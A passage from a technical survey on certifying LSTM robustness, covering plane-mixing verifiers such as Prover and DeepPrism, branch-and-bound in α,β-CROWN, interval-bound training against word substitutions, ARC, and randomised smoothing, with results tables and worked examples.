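$$L_A = 0.04\,o+0.46\,c+0.01, \qquad L_B = 0.13\,o+0.63\,c-0.17.$$

In this example $o$ runs from 0.4 to 1.6 and $c$ from 0.23 to 0.77. (The published range for $c$, −0.79 to 0.62, must be a misprint, since $c$ reaches 0.77 at $x=1.2$.) At the centre of that rectangle the planes have heights of 0.28 and 0.27, so they leave almost the same volume. Substituting each one back to the input, with all other planes unchanged, gives:

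| Lower plane for $h_2$ | Bound on the margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| $L_A$ | $-0.036\,x-0.057$ | −0.10, at $x=1.2$ |
| $L_B$ | $0.038\,x-0.074$ | −0.12, at $x=-1.2$ |
| $0.31\,L_A+0.69\,L_B$ | $0.015\,x-0.069$ | −0.09, at $x=-1.2$ |

The first row differs from the published −0.11 only because of rounding. The mixture gives a better bound than either plane alone because the planes' slopes in $x$ have opposite signs and largely cancel. Once Prover has also adjusted the planes for the other products, the bound rises to 0.01 and the certificate succeeds.

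### Mixing planes with learned weights

A mixture like this is always sound. Suppose $L_0,\dots,L_4$ all lie below the surface $f$ on the whole rectangle, and the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Then at every point

$$\sum_{k}\lambda_k L_k(v,z)\;\le\;\sum_k\lambda_k f(v,z)\;=\;f(v,z).$$

The same argument with the inequality reversed covers upper planes. The weights must be non-negative as well as add up to 1, because a combination such as $2L_0-L_1$ can rise above the surface. Every plane must also hold on the whole rectangle, not just on the part that produced it.

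Prover obtains four of its five candidates by cutting the rectangle into two triangles along each diagonal. For each triangle it fits a plane as before, sampling points only from that triangle but keeping the plane sound on the full rectangle. It fits the fifth to points sampled across the whole rectangle. The triangles serve only to produce planes with different slopes, and the final proof still uses one lower and one upper plane per product.

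Prover then sets the weights by gradient descent, separately for each competing class. It starts from random numbers and uses a softmax to turn them into positive weights that add up to 1. It computes the lower bound on the margin by backward substitution, follows the gradient of that bound with respect to the weights, and repeats for at most 100 steps, stopping as soon as the bound is positive. An LSTM with 7 frames and 32 units has 640 gate products, so with five lower and five upper candidates per product, it has 6,400 weights to set for each competing class. Any weights along the way give a valid bound, so the descent doesn't have to converge.

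POPQORN's gradient descent, by contrast, aims only at a close fit to each product.

### Images, speech and motion sensors

Ryou and colleagues tested Prover with single planes and with mixed planes. The next table gives their results for LSTMs that classify handwritten digits, where each pixel in every frame may change by up to 0.01. The percentages are calculated over 100 correctly classified images.

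| Frames | Units | Layers | Certified, single planes (%) | Certified, mixed planes (%) | Seconds, mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89 | 91 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73 | 92 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65 | 95 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92 | 93 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95 | 95 | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56 | 63 | 32.1 |

Mixing planes hardly helps the one-layer networks with 4 frames, but it raises the share of images certified by 19 percentage points with two layers and 30 with three. Ryou and colleagues suggest that extra layers give the optimiser more planes to adjust, whereas extra layers only add error when the planes are fixed. The benefit also grows with the size of the perturbation. For the two-layer network at a perturbation of 0.013, single planes certify 39% of the images and mixed planes certify 89%.

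In a comparison with POPQORN, they perturbed one frame at a time in ten images and searched for the largest certifiable radius. Single planes gave larger radii than POPQORN for every frame, and mixed planes gave even larger ones. For the first frame, which took longest, the average time per image was 65 seconds with single planes, 348 with mixed planes and 2,160 with POPQORN.

In the speech tests, the audio first passes through a Fourier transform, a squaring step, a bank of frequency filters and a logarithm. Prover also bounds the square and the logarithm with lines. When Ryou and colleagues replaced these lines with intervals, the share of spoken digits that Prover certified with single planes fell from 86% to 61% at −90 decibels and from 70% to 20% at −80 decibels.

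The spoken-digit network has two LSTM layers of 32 units and reads about 15 frames per recording. At −70 decibels, the loudest perturbation tested, mixed planes certify twice as many recordings as single planes do. On Google Speech Commands, mixed planes certify 75% at −110 decibels and 46% at −100, more than single planes do at both levels. This takes longer because it requires tuning the weights against 34 competing words.

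The largest network, with four layers of 256 units, recognises six activities from a phone's motion sensors. Mixed planes certified more inputs than single planes at every perturbation size. Despite the network's size, verification was quicker than for speech, because each input has only five competing classes.

### Triangles or rectangles

Ryou and colleagues chose triangles because they worked best in their tests. Lin and colleagues revisited the choice with DeepPrism, which keeps Prover's mixing procedure but fits the candidate planes with its own objective. They compared eight ways of dividing the rectangle. These are the percentages certified for digit LSTMs with 4 frames and 32 units per layer, at a perturbation of 0.020:

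| Division | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | Time, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 triangles | 21 | 18 | 1 | 14.5 |
| 4 triangles | 23 | 20 | 9 | 22.1 |
| 2 rectangles, cut one way | 21 | 7 | 0 | 17.1 |
| 2 rectangles, cut the other way | 21 | 28 | 5 | 19.5 |
| 4 rectangles | 23 | 54 | 15 | 21.7 |
| 9 rectangles | 23 | 57 | 15 | 31.7 |
| 16 rectangles | 23 | 64 | 15 | 38.4 |

For the two-layer network, four rectangles certify far more than four triangles in about the same time, although both divisions produce five candidates. Sixteen rectangles add another 10 percentage points. Few of the other networks show such a difference. With three layers, using more than four rectangles brings no improvement. With one layer, the choice among these three divisions barely matters. For example, with seven frames and a perturbation of 0.011, four triangles certify 70% and sixteen rectangles 71%, compared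 with 37% for two triangles.

The times have no stated unit, but the limit of 120 seconds per image implies seconds. The table's 38.4 for the two-layer network with sixteen rectangles is probably a copying error. At all six perturbation sizes, that network's times for nine and sixteen rectangles are identical to the times that the longer version of the DeepPrism paper gives for four rectangles on two other networks. On the remaining digit networks, sixteen rectangles take roughly two and a half times as long as four, which would be 50 to 55 seconds for the two-layer network.

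More candidate planes don't guarantee more certificates. On Google Speech Commands at −100 decibels, DeepPrism certifies 46% with single planes but only 31% with two triangles. The plane for the whole rectangle is among the candidates, so putting all the weight on it would reproduce the single-plane result. If both tests used the same network and recordings, the search for weights must cause the drop. A verifier can avoid this by trying the single planes first. Using sixteen rectangles raises the rate to 67% on this task but takes more than twice as long.

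Mixing several planes also removes most of DeepPrism's advantage over Prover. Lin and colleagues found that DeepPrism then did only slightly better and took longer, and they concluded that how each plane is fitted no longer matters much. This makes sense if the optimiser can build similar mixtures from either method's candidate planes. In the longer version of the paper, they qualify this conclusion, saying that DeepPrism's lead on digits widens as the perturbation grows.

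### Two closed-form planes and one adjustable weight

A mixture doesn't require linear programs. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which handles many kinds of network and won the international verification competition in 2023 and 2024, treats an LSTM's sigmoid, tanh and multiplication as separate operations. For a product $xy$ with $x\in[l_x,u_x]$ and $y\in[l_y,u_y]$, it mixes the two McCormick lower planes:

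$$xy\;\ge\;\alpha\left(l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y\right)+(1-\alpha)\left(u_y x+u_x y-u_x u_y\right),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The upper planes have their own weight. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added this rule to α,β-CROWN. Earlier work on transformers had fixed $\alpha=1$, although the choice between the two planes can matter a great deal, as in the example of a gate and a state that move together. Gradient descent on the margin can now make this choice separately for each product.

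### Splitting a neuron's range

Even the best mixture is a single plane over the whole rectangle, and a plane can't match a curved surface exactly. Branching works around this limit by splitting the verification problem into cases. If a neuron's value $v$ lies in $[l,u]$, the verifier picks a point $p$ in that interval and handles $v\le p$ and $v\ge p$ separately. Every permitted input falls into at least one case, so proving a positive margin in both completes the certificate.

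Each case covers a narrower range, so its lines and planes are tighter. For a product, halving the range of one factor halves the average gap under a McCormick plane. Further splits can shrink the gap as far as necessary, but $k$ successive splits can produce $2^k$ cases.

GenBaB, the branching method that Shi and colleagues built into α,β-CROWN, starts only when ordinary bound propagation has failed. It keeps a pool of unproved cases, splits them further, discards those whose margin bound becomes positive and stops when the pool is empty or time runs out. Besides the narrower range, it uses the condition $v\le p$ directly, by bounding

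$$\text{margin}+\beta\,(v-p),\qquad \beta\ge0.$$

In this case $v-p$ is never positive, so any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. The multiplier $\beta$ is another parameter to tune.

GenBaB chooses the split point $p$ that minimises the total gap between the upper and lower bounds over the two halves. For ReLU, the best $p$ is zero, where the function bends. For a product alone, it is the midpoint, because the volume of the gap is proportional to $(p-l)^2+(u-p)^2$. An LSTM's cell state feeds both a tanh and the next step's forget-gate product, so a single split tightens the bounds on both, and GenBaB minimises the sum of their gaps. It computes the best split points in advance for a grid of ranges between −5 and 5 and stores them in a table. This is done once per model and took 761 seconds for an LSTM.

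Choosing the neuron is harder, since computing the true bound after every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. Splitting $v$ changes only the relaxations of the functions that $v$ feeds directly, so the verifier can reuse its stored bounds for everything after them. This gives the margin a new bound of the form $Av+C$. GenBaB then replaces $v$ with a linear function of the network's input that it saved from the first attempt, which lets it skip the layers in between. An older rule for ReLU networks discards terms like $Av$ instead.

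On one feed-forward sigmoid network, α,β-CROWN certified 28 of 100 difficult images without branching. Branching with the older rule for choosing neurons and splitting at midpoints raised this to 34. Switching to the new rule raised it to 57, and adding precomputed split points raised it to 58. Choosing the right neuron mattered much more than choosing where to split it. Shi and colleagues don't give this breakdown for LSTMs.

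### Branching on LSTMs

Their LSTM tests use one of Prover's digit networks and two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each figure is the number of inputs out of 100.

| Network | Perturbation | Prover | α,β-CROWN without branching | GenBaB | Not broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 frames, 32 units | 0.01 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 1/255 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
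| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 1/255 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are low partly because Shi and colleagues had removed every image that plain CROWN could certify or an attack could break. On the digits, Prover's 63 matches its published result with mixed planes, so α,β-CROWN without branching certifies 19 more inputs than Prover with refinement. Prover was designed for LSTMs, while α,β-CROWN is a general verifier that relaxes the factors first. α,β-CROWN may do better because it can adjust the lines for sigmoid and tanh as well as the planes for products, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

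Branching itself verified only two to five more inputs on LSTMs, with up to 300 seconds allowed for each. It helped far more with vision transformers and some feed-forward networks. One possible reason is that GenBaB saves time by updating only the split neuron's range. In an LSTM, a tighter range at an early step should narrow the ranges at every later step, but GenBaB doesn't recompute them.

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) does recompute the later ranges after each split. Its verifier starts from POPQORN's bounds and splits neurons in time order, so that early splits can tighten the later ranges. It ranks neurons by SHAP scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to the predicted class's score. These scores are a less direct guide to which neurons to split than GenBaB's estimate, because a neuron can contribute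 a lot even when its relaxation is already tight. For LSTMs, the verifier chooses split points much as GenBaB does, by minimising the area between the bounding lines.

Lin and Hong raised the perturbation in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds first failed, then tried refinement at that size. Small digit LSTMs with two frames had 34 to 50 failures per network, and refinement certified 19 to 38 of them. With seven frames, it certified only 8 to 15 out of 50. They attribute the decline to their fixed budget of at most 31 splits, which removes a smaller share of the total error when there are more frames. Each success is also a modest gain, since it may extend the certified radius by only 0.001.

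None of these experiments establishes which verifier is best for LSTMs. Lin and Hong compare their method only with unrefined bounds of POPQORN's kind, and DeepPrism's comparisons cover Prover and RNN-Guard but neither α,β-CROWN nor GenBaB. The published results don't rank DeepPrism against GenBaB either, because they are reported at different perturbation sizes. For a digit LSTM with 7 frames and 32 units, GenBaB certifies 84% at a perturbation of 0.010. For a network of the same size, DeepPrism with sixteen rectangles certifies 92% at 0.008 and 71% at 0.011, so its result at 0.010 could be higher or lower than GenBaB's. The trained networks and test images may also differ. The two approaches could also be combined by using DeepPrism's planes inside each of GenBaB's branches.

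## Training LSTM text classifiers with interval bounds against word substitutions

Most of the verifiers described so far take a trained LSTM as given and search for tighter bounds. Jia and colleagues instead kept interval bounds, the loosest kind but the fastest to compute, and trained the network until those bounds were tight enough to certify some of its predictions. On film reviews, an ordinary LSTM has a certified accuracy of zero under interval bounds, while one trained this way reaches 63%, even though the attacker may replace every word at once. RNN-Guard later trained networks on zonotope bounds in a similar way.

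### Which words the attacker may use

Jia and colleagues adapted their substitution sets from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues. A word's neighbours are the eight nearest words in an embedding space that keeps antonyms far apart, excluding any beyond a distance limit. This space is used only to define the sets, and the classifier reads separate 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings.

At test time, a language model removes replacements that don't fit the sentence. A replacement stays in the set if it lowers the log-probability of the surrounding text, up to six words on either side, by at most 5. Training uses the unfiltered sets, so it covers more substitutions than the test does.

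A simpler defence, giving each word the same embedding as its neighbours, would also give "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible" the same embedding. Neighbours have neighbours of their own, and following these links puts 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group.

The sets also determine which changes a certificate covers. Nearly half the vocabulary, 24,389 words, has no neighbours, so the attacker can't change those words. Some other words have neighbours that alter the meaning. In the attacked reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "worst" becomes "toughest" and "creepy guy" becomes "terrifying buddy". A certificate covers these replacements but not an inserted word or a paraphrase.

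Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the vocabulary before classifying a review. Otherwise, the network could have been certified as robust by relying on these words, which the attacker can't replace. It can still rely on vocabulary words that have no neighbours, because the attacker can't replace those either.

### Why the learned layer comes before the box

How tightly a box fits the allowed words depends on the coordinates of their embeddings. Suppose the allowed words are "film", "movie" and "movies", with two-number embeddings that lie close to a diagonal line. A small layer then computes

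$$z_1=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1+1),\qquad z_2=\text{ReLU}(0.5\,x_1+0.5\,x_2).$$

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| "film", original embedding | 1 | 1 |
| "movie", original embedding | 2 | 2.2 |
| "movies", original embedding | 3 | 2.8 |
| "film", after the layer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "movie", after the layer | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| "movies", after the layer | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Layer first, then box | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 2.9 |
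| Box first, then layer | 0 to 2.8 | 1.0 to 2.9 |

If the verifier applies the layer first, it computes $z_1$ only for the three real words, and the resulting values are nearly equal. If it draws the box first, the box includes the corner $(3,1)$, which is far from all three words, and the range of $z_1$ is seven times as wide.

This order is possible because the layer handles each word separately, and each position has at most nine allowed words. Once the LSTM starts combining words, the number of cases multiplies, so the verifier has to compute the boxes before then.

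Jia and colleagues train the layer together with the rest of the network, so the layer can find directions in which similar words agree. In their convolutional network (CNN), the layer narrowed the boxes for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours, compared with 54.5% under ordinary training. The CNN reached 72.5% certified accuracy on development data with the box drawn after the layer, but they could get no more than 52.2% with the box drawn before it or with no layer at all.

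### From the box to a training loss

The interval rules then propagate the boxes through the LSTM one time step at a time. The classifier processes the review in both directions, averages the hidden states over all positions and passes the average through a small feed-forward network. This network outputs a single score $s$, positive for a favourable review and negative for an unfavourable one. A favourable review is certified if the whole interval for $s$ lies above zero.

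Let $s_{\text{worst}}$ be the end of that interval closer to the wrong class. Training minimises

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(s)+\kappa\,L(s_{\text{worst}}),$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\kappa$ is 0.8 for film reviews. Take a favourable review with a score of 2 and a lower bound of −1. Its ordinary loss is 0.13 and its worst-case loss is 1.31, for a weighted total of 1.08. Nearly all of this comes from the bound, so gradient descent mostly works on raising the bound.

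At the start of training the boxes would produce very wide intervals. Jia and colleagues therefore shrink each box towards the original word by a factor $\epsilon$:

$$\ell_j \leftarrow \phi_j-\epsilon(\phi_j-\ell_j),\qquad u_j \leftarrow \phi_j+\epsilon(u_j-\phi_j),$$

where $\phi_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the original word's embedding and $[\ell_j,u_j]$ is the full range. For the LSTM, both $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ start at 0 and rise steadily over 20 passes through the training data, $\epsilon$ to 1 and $\kappa$ to 0.8.

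With this schedule, the LSTM's certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews was 62.5%. It fell to 43.7% when training used full-sized boxes ($\epsilon = 1$) from the start while the penalty weight $\kappa$ still grew from 0, but was 62.0% when both started at their final values. In the 43.7% case, the small early penalty may have let the network settle into weights with very wide bounds, which were then hard to repair. The CNN instead did worst, at 65.3%, when both started at their final values.

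An epoch of this training takes two to four times as long as an ordinary one. Certifying is fast. For the CNN, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

### Results on film reviews

Jia and colleagues computed certified accuracy on 1,000 test reviews from IMDB. They also ran a genetic algorithm that searches for harmful combinations of substitutions. Accuracy under this attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Data augmentation, the usual defence at the time, adds four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data.

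| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | Data augmentation | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | Interval bounds | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| CNN | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| CNN | Data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| CNN | Interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Average of word vectors | Interval bounds | 70.5 | 68.9 |

Jia and colleagues suggest that the LSTM does worse than the CNN because looseness in the bounds builds up along its long chain of computations. By the end of training, however, little looseness remains, since the LSTM's true robust accuracy on these reviews must lie between 63.0% and 64.7%. Perfect bounds could therefore add at most 1.7 points to its verified accuracy. If loose bounds explain the gap, they do so by affecting training, where they rule out weights that would classify better but produce wide intervals.

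Interval training lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews, which fits this explanation. The CNN drops from 89% to 81%. Jia and colleagues give no such figure for the LSTM, but Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, list 89.1% for an ordinary bidirectional LSTM and 77.6% for one trained with interval bounds. The networks also underfit. The interval-trained CNN classifies only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider didn't help.

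Interval training did change how the CNN fails. Attacks on the ordinary CNN sometimes needed many substitutions, 15 in one review, while attacks on the interval-trained CNN either succeeded after a couple or failed altogether. The interval-trained CNN's remaining errors were mostly on reviews where its confidence was already low before the attack. It had given the correct class more than 70% confidence in only 14% of them, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN.

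Jia and colleagues built an artificial task to check whether an LSTM with narrow bounds can still remember anything. The network reads between 3 and 10 words and has to decide whether the first and last are the same. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, so it had learned to keep the first word in its state and ignore the words in between. This took a larger network, with 300 hidden units, and 50 epochs of ordinary training before the boxes began to grow. Interval training therefore doesn't rule out memory, but these sequences are much shorter than a film review, which can run to hundreds of words.

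### An interval rule for attention

Jia and colleagues also trained a classifier with attention, which computes a score for each word, turns the scores into weights with a softmax and takes a weighted sum of word vectors. The softmax weight of word $c$ is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. If the scores $z_j$ lie in $[\ell_j,u_j]$, the weight is therefore at most

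$$\frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c}+\sum_{j\ne c}e^{\ell_j}},$$

and exchanging the roles of $\ell$ and $u$ gives the lower bound. To avoid overflow, Jia and colleagues compute both in logarithms.

If the scores can vary independently, the rule is exact for each weight, but it does not preserve the constraint that the weights add up to 1. With two words whose scores both lie in $[0,1]$, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both words have the value 1 in some coordinate, the weighted sum is always exactly 1, but the interval bounds on it are 0.54 and 1.46.

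The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With interval training, the attention classifier had 73.7% accuracy under attack and 72.4% certified accuracy. With ordinary training, the figures were 40.3% and 1.4%. With data augmentation, they were 70.8% and 1.4%. Data augmentation probably came close to interval training under attack because these sentences are short and have far fewer variants than a film review.

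The attacker could change only the second sentence. Each attention score compares a word from one sentence with a word from the other, so one side of every comparison was fixed. This made the test easier than one using attention within a single altered text, where both sides vary.

### Limiting how many words change

Assuming that an attacker may replace every word is harsh, and training under that assumption lowers accuracy. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, instead allows at most $\delta$ substitutions per sentence, a limit that a box around each word can't express.

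Huang and colleagues list every sentence that differs from the original $x_0$ by one substitution, and write $d_m$ for the change in the embeddings that substitution $m$ causes. They then take the convex hull of $x_0$ and the points $x_0+\delta d_m$, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. A sentence with $\delta$ substitutions always lies inside, because it is the average of $\delta$ of these points:

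$$x_0+d_1+\dots+d_\delta=\frac1\delta\sum_{m=1}^{\delta}\left(x_0+\delta d_m\right).$$

An affine function over a convex hull reaches its extremes at the corners. The verifier therefore evaluates the first layer at each corner, keeps the smallest and largest values for each neuron, and uses ordinary interval arithmetic for the later layers.

The hull works best when many words have similar effects. Suppose changing one word can raise a neuron's input by 1, and changing any of four others can raise it by 0.1. With $\delta=2$, the true maximum rise is 1.1, but the hull gives $2\times1=2$, and letting all five words change gives 1.4. If each of the five words could raise the input by 1, the hull would give the exact maximum of 2, while letting all of them change would give 5.

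The hull method also needs a first layer that reads several words together, and Huang and colleagues tested it only on CNNs. An LSTM reads one word per step, so the hull would give each step the range for one substitution, enlarged by a factor of $\delta$. The interval calculation would then let all the steps reach their extremes together, which could make the bounds even looser than those from Jia and colleagues' boxes.

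Their experiments also help in judging attacks, because the sentences were short enough to test every permitted variant. On film-review sentences with up to three typing errors, a CNN trained on attacked examples kept 74.9% accuracy under a gradient-based attack called HotFlip, but only 25.8% of its predictions were correct on every variant. For the CNN trained with interval bounds, both figures were 73.1%. Replacing words with synonyms instead of adding typing errors produced far fewer variants, and the attack was much more reliable. The CNN trained on attacked examples then kept 76.8% accuracy under attack, and 74.6% of its predictions were correct on every variant.

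### Counting changes as the LSTM reads: ARC

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) solved the counting problem for LSTMs with a method called ARC. ARC also handles insertions and deletions, which methods with one box per position cannot handle because these edits shift every later word to a new time step.

The user describes the permitted changes as rules, in a small language that the same three researchers had introduced in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). Each rule says which words it applies to, what may replace them and how often it may be used. Take two rules: delete a stop word such as "to" or "the", and replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". Let $H_j^{d,s}$ be a box containing every state the LSTM can be in after input word $j$, with exactly $d$ deletions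 and $s$ substitutions so far. Then

$$H_j^{d,s}=\text{LSTM}\left(x_j,H_{j-1}^{d,s}\right)\;\sqcup\;\text{LSTM}\left(R(x_j),H_{j-1}^{d,s-1}\right)\;\sqcup\;H_{j-1}^{d-1,s}.$$

The first term covers the case where word $x_j$ is unchanged. The second covers replacing it, where $R(x_j)$ is the box around the replacements, and the third covers skipping it. A term is omitted if its rule doesn't apply to $x_j$. The symbol $\sqcup$ denotes the smallest box that contains all the boxes it joins.

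For "to the movie" with at most one use of each rule, these are the word sequences that each box covers:

| Input read so far | No change | One deletion | One substitution | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | to | (nothing) | | |
| to the | to the | the; to | | |
| to the movie | to the movie | the movie; to movie | to the film; to the movies | the film; the movies; to film; to movies |

ARC fills this table with seven evaluations of the LSTM cell, while running the network separately on all nine sentences takes 21 evaluations. The saving grows quickly with length, because the number of boxes per word depends only on the rules, while the number of sentences can grow exponentially. However, joining boxes loosens the bounds. For example, joining $[1,2]$ and $[10,12]$ gives $[1,12]$, and no sentence can produce most of the values in that interval.

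The same scheme handles duplicating a word by adding a term that feeds $x_j$ to the LSTM twice. auto_LiRPA had already used an equivalent table for substitutions alone.

Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs on ARC's bounds, again combining ordinary and worst-case loss. They used SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and allowed up to two uses of each rule. The last column comes from testing every permitted variant.

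| Permitted changes | Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified (%) | Truly robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6 | 4.6 | 68.9 |
| Deletions, synonyms | HotFlip examples | 84.0 | 4.3 | 74.6 |
| Deletions, synonyms | ARC | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| Duplications, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6 | 0.5 | 55.1 |
| Duplications, synonyms | HotFlip examples | 82.5 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
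| Duplications, synonyms | ARC | 80.2 | 55.4 | 64.0 |
| Deletions, duplications | Ordinary | 84.6 | 1.2 | 65.2 |
| Deletions, duplications | HotFlip examples | 84.4 | 0.0 | 68.7 |
| Deletions, duplications | ARC | 82.6 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The ordinary LSTM is robust on 55% to 69% of the sentences, but interval bounds can certify almost none of this robustness. Training on ARC's bounds raises true robustness by 8 to 9 points and certified accuracy by 55 to 68 points. Most of the gain in certified accuracy therefore comes from making the network easier to bound.

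The bounds loosen as the attacker is allowed more edits. For the LSTM trained with duplications and synonyms, certified accuracy falls from 63.7% with one use of each rule to 49.5% with three, while true robustness falls only from 67.3% to 61.9%. With five uses, a sentence can have about $10^{10}$ variants, and ARC still certifies 41.7%. Checking the whole test set takes a few minutes on one GPU.

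Zhang and colleagues also trained bidirectional LSTMs on full IMDB reviews against at most two synonym substitutions. They compared these models with ones trained using Jia and colleagues' method and ASCC, a defence that trains on the worst inputs a gradient search can find.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified (%) | Truly robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 76.8 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
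| ARC | 86.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 |
| ASCC | 82.8 | 0.0 | 80.8 |

Interval training lowers ordinary accuracy, but limiting the attacker to two word substitutions recovers most of the loss. The comparison with Jia and colleagues is uneven because their network was designed to withstand any number of substitutions. ASCC also trains against unlimited substitutions and produces the most robust network of the three, but interval bounds can't certify that network on any review. Someone who needs a proof of robustness therefore has to accept a slightly less robust classifier.

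Zhang and colleagues also compared ARC with POPQORN on 100 sentences with up to three synonyms. The test was harder for POPQORN, because they had to give it a ball around each word large enough to reach the furthest synonym. On an LSTM trained with ARC's bounds, ARC certified 67% of the sentences and POPQORN certified 22%, although POPQORN crashed on 45%. On an ordinary LSTM, POPQORN's linear bounds certified 28% and ARC's intervals certified 5%. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

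### Certified accuracy since ARC

Much of the later work on word substitutions uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common answer. If the random changes hide most of the difference between the original text and an attacked one, the vote shares for the two texts can't differ much. The method works for large transformers because it needs no bounds on the network's inner layers. But the verifier can only estimate the vote shares from samples, so each certificate holds with a stated confidence, and it applies to the smoothed classifier rather than to the underlying network.

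*SAFER* (2020) makes many copies of a text, randomly replacing each word with one from a set of related words, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on the copies. The more the sets for a word and its synonyms overlap, the less a substitution can shift the vote. Zhang and colleagues tested SAFER on one of their IMDB networks, allowing up to two substitutions. It certified 86.7% of reviews at 99% confidence, while interval bounds certified 79.6%. On a network trained only with data augmentation, SAFER certified 89.7% and interval bounds certified 0.1%.

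Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined smoothing with intervals in CISS, the method introduced in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. A shallow CNN trained with interval bounds encodes the text, and the intervals bound how far any combination of substitutions can move the encoding. CISS then adds random noise to the encoding many times, classifies each noisy copy with BERT, a transformer, and outputs the most common class. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the copies is assigned to one class, no shift shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the output, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.977$, this distance is about 2.

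Zhao and colleagues tested three methods on Jia and colleagues' substitution sets, with no limit on the number of changed words:

| Method | Network | IMDB, certified (%) | Yelp, certified (%) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | CNN | 68.60 | 83.81 | Proof |
| SAFER | BERT | 69.20 | 80.63 | 99.9% confidence |
| CISS | CNN encoder and BERT | 76.45 | 90.58 | 99.9% confidence |

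Zhao and colleagues also tried interval training on BERT itself, but the bounds were too loose to use. The CNN's 68.60% is lower than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported, at least partly because Zhao and colleagues left out the language-model filter, so the attacker had more words to choose from. None of these networks is an LSTM. Jia and colleagues' LSTM scored 63.0% on IMDB, below all three, even with the filter.

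Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) extend interval training in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They train the word embeddings, from which the interval bounds are calculated, for certified robustness. They report better results than earlier certified defences, including on substitutions that did not appear in training.

Two recent papers on LSTMs report higher figures, but these are not certified accuracy in the sense used here. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, bound how fast an LSTM cell's output can change with its input and penalise large bounds during training. They report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB. The follow-up, *S-GBT*, adds a bound on curvature and lists the same 84.3% as the earlier method's accuracy under one particular attack.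 Its own results, up to 92.4% for an LSTM on IMDB, are also accuracies under attack, measured on 1,000 reviews that the network had already classified correctly. Bouri and colleagues also compute their bound only for the last cell in each reading direction, so it doesn't cover how a change to an earlier word affects the state that reaches that cell. The networks may well be robust, but these figures don't prove it. Huang and colleagues' experiment with typing errors shows how far accuracy under attack can exceed true robust accuracy.

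For large language models, the certificates usually cover a limited number of changed words. *CluCERT* (2025) keeps a random selection of $s$ words out of $n$ in each copy. If the attacker has changed $d$ words, the chance that a copy contains none of them is

$$\binom{n-d}{s}\bigg/\binom{n}{s}.$$

If 10 words of a 100-word text are kept at random and an attack changes 3 of the 100, the chance that none of the changed words is kept is 73%. The attack can therefore move a class's share of the votes by at most 27 percentage points, and a class with more than about 77% of the votes keeps its majority. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts its rate of random deletion to the input, and certifies more than two earlier smoothing methods do, especially on long texts. It reports certified accuracy as a curve over the size of the permitted change, to show how quickly the guarantee weakens.

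## Why bounds loosen as the sequence grows

Between 4 and 14 time steps, POPQORN's certified radii fell by about half, although the attacks needed slightly larger changes. A short recursion shows how a bound can loosen like this. Let $w(t)$ be the half-width of the state's range after step $t$, meaning the distance from its centre to either end. Suppose each step multiplies the previous half-width by $r$, and the new perturbed frame adds $d$:

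$$w(t)=r\,w(t-1)+d,\qquad w(0)=0.$$

Written out, $w(t)=d\,(1+r+\dots+r^{t-1})$. If $r$ is below 1, this levels off at $d/(1-r)$. Otherwise it grows without limit. For $d=0.02$:

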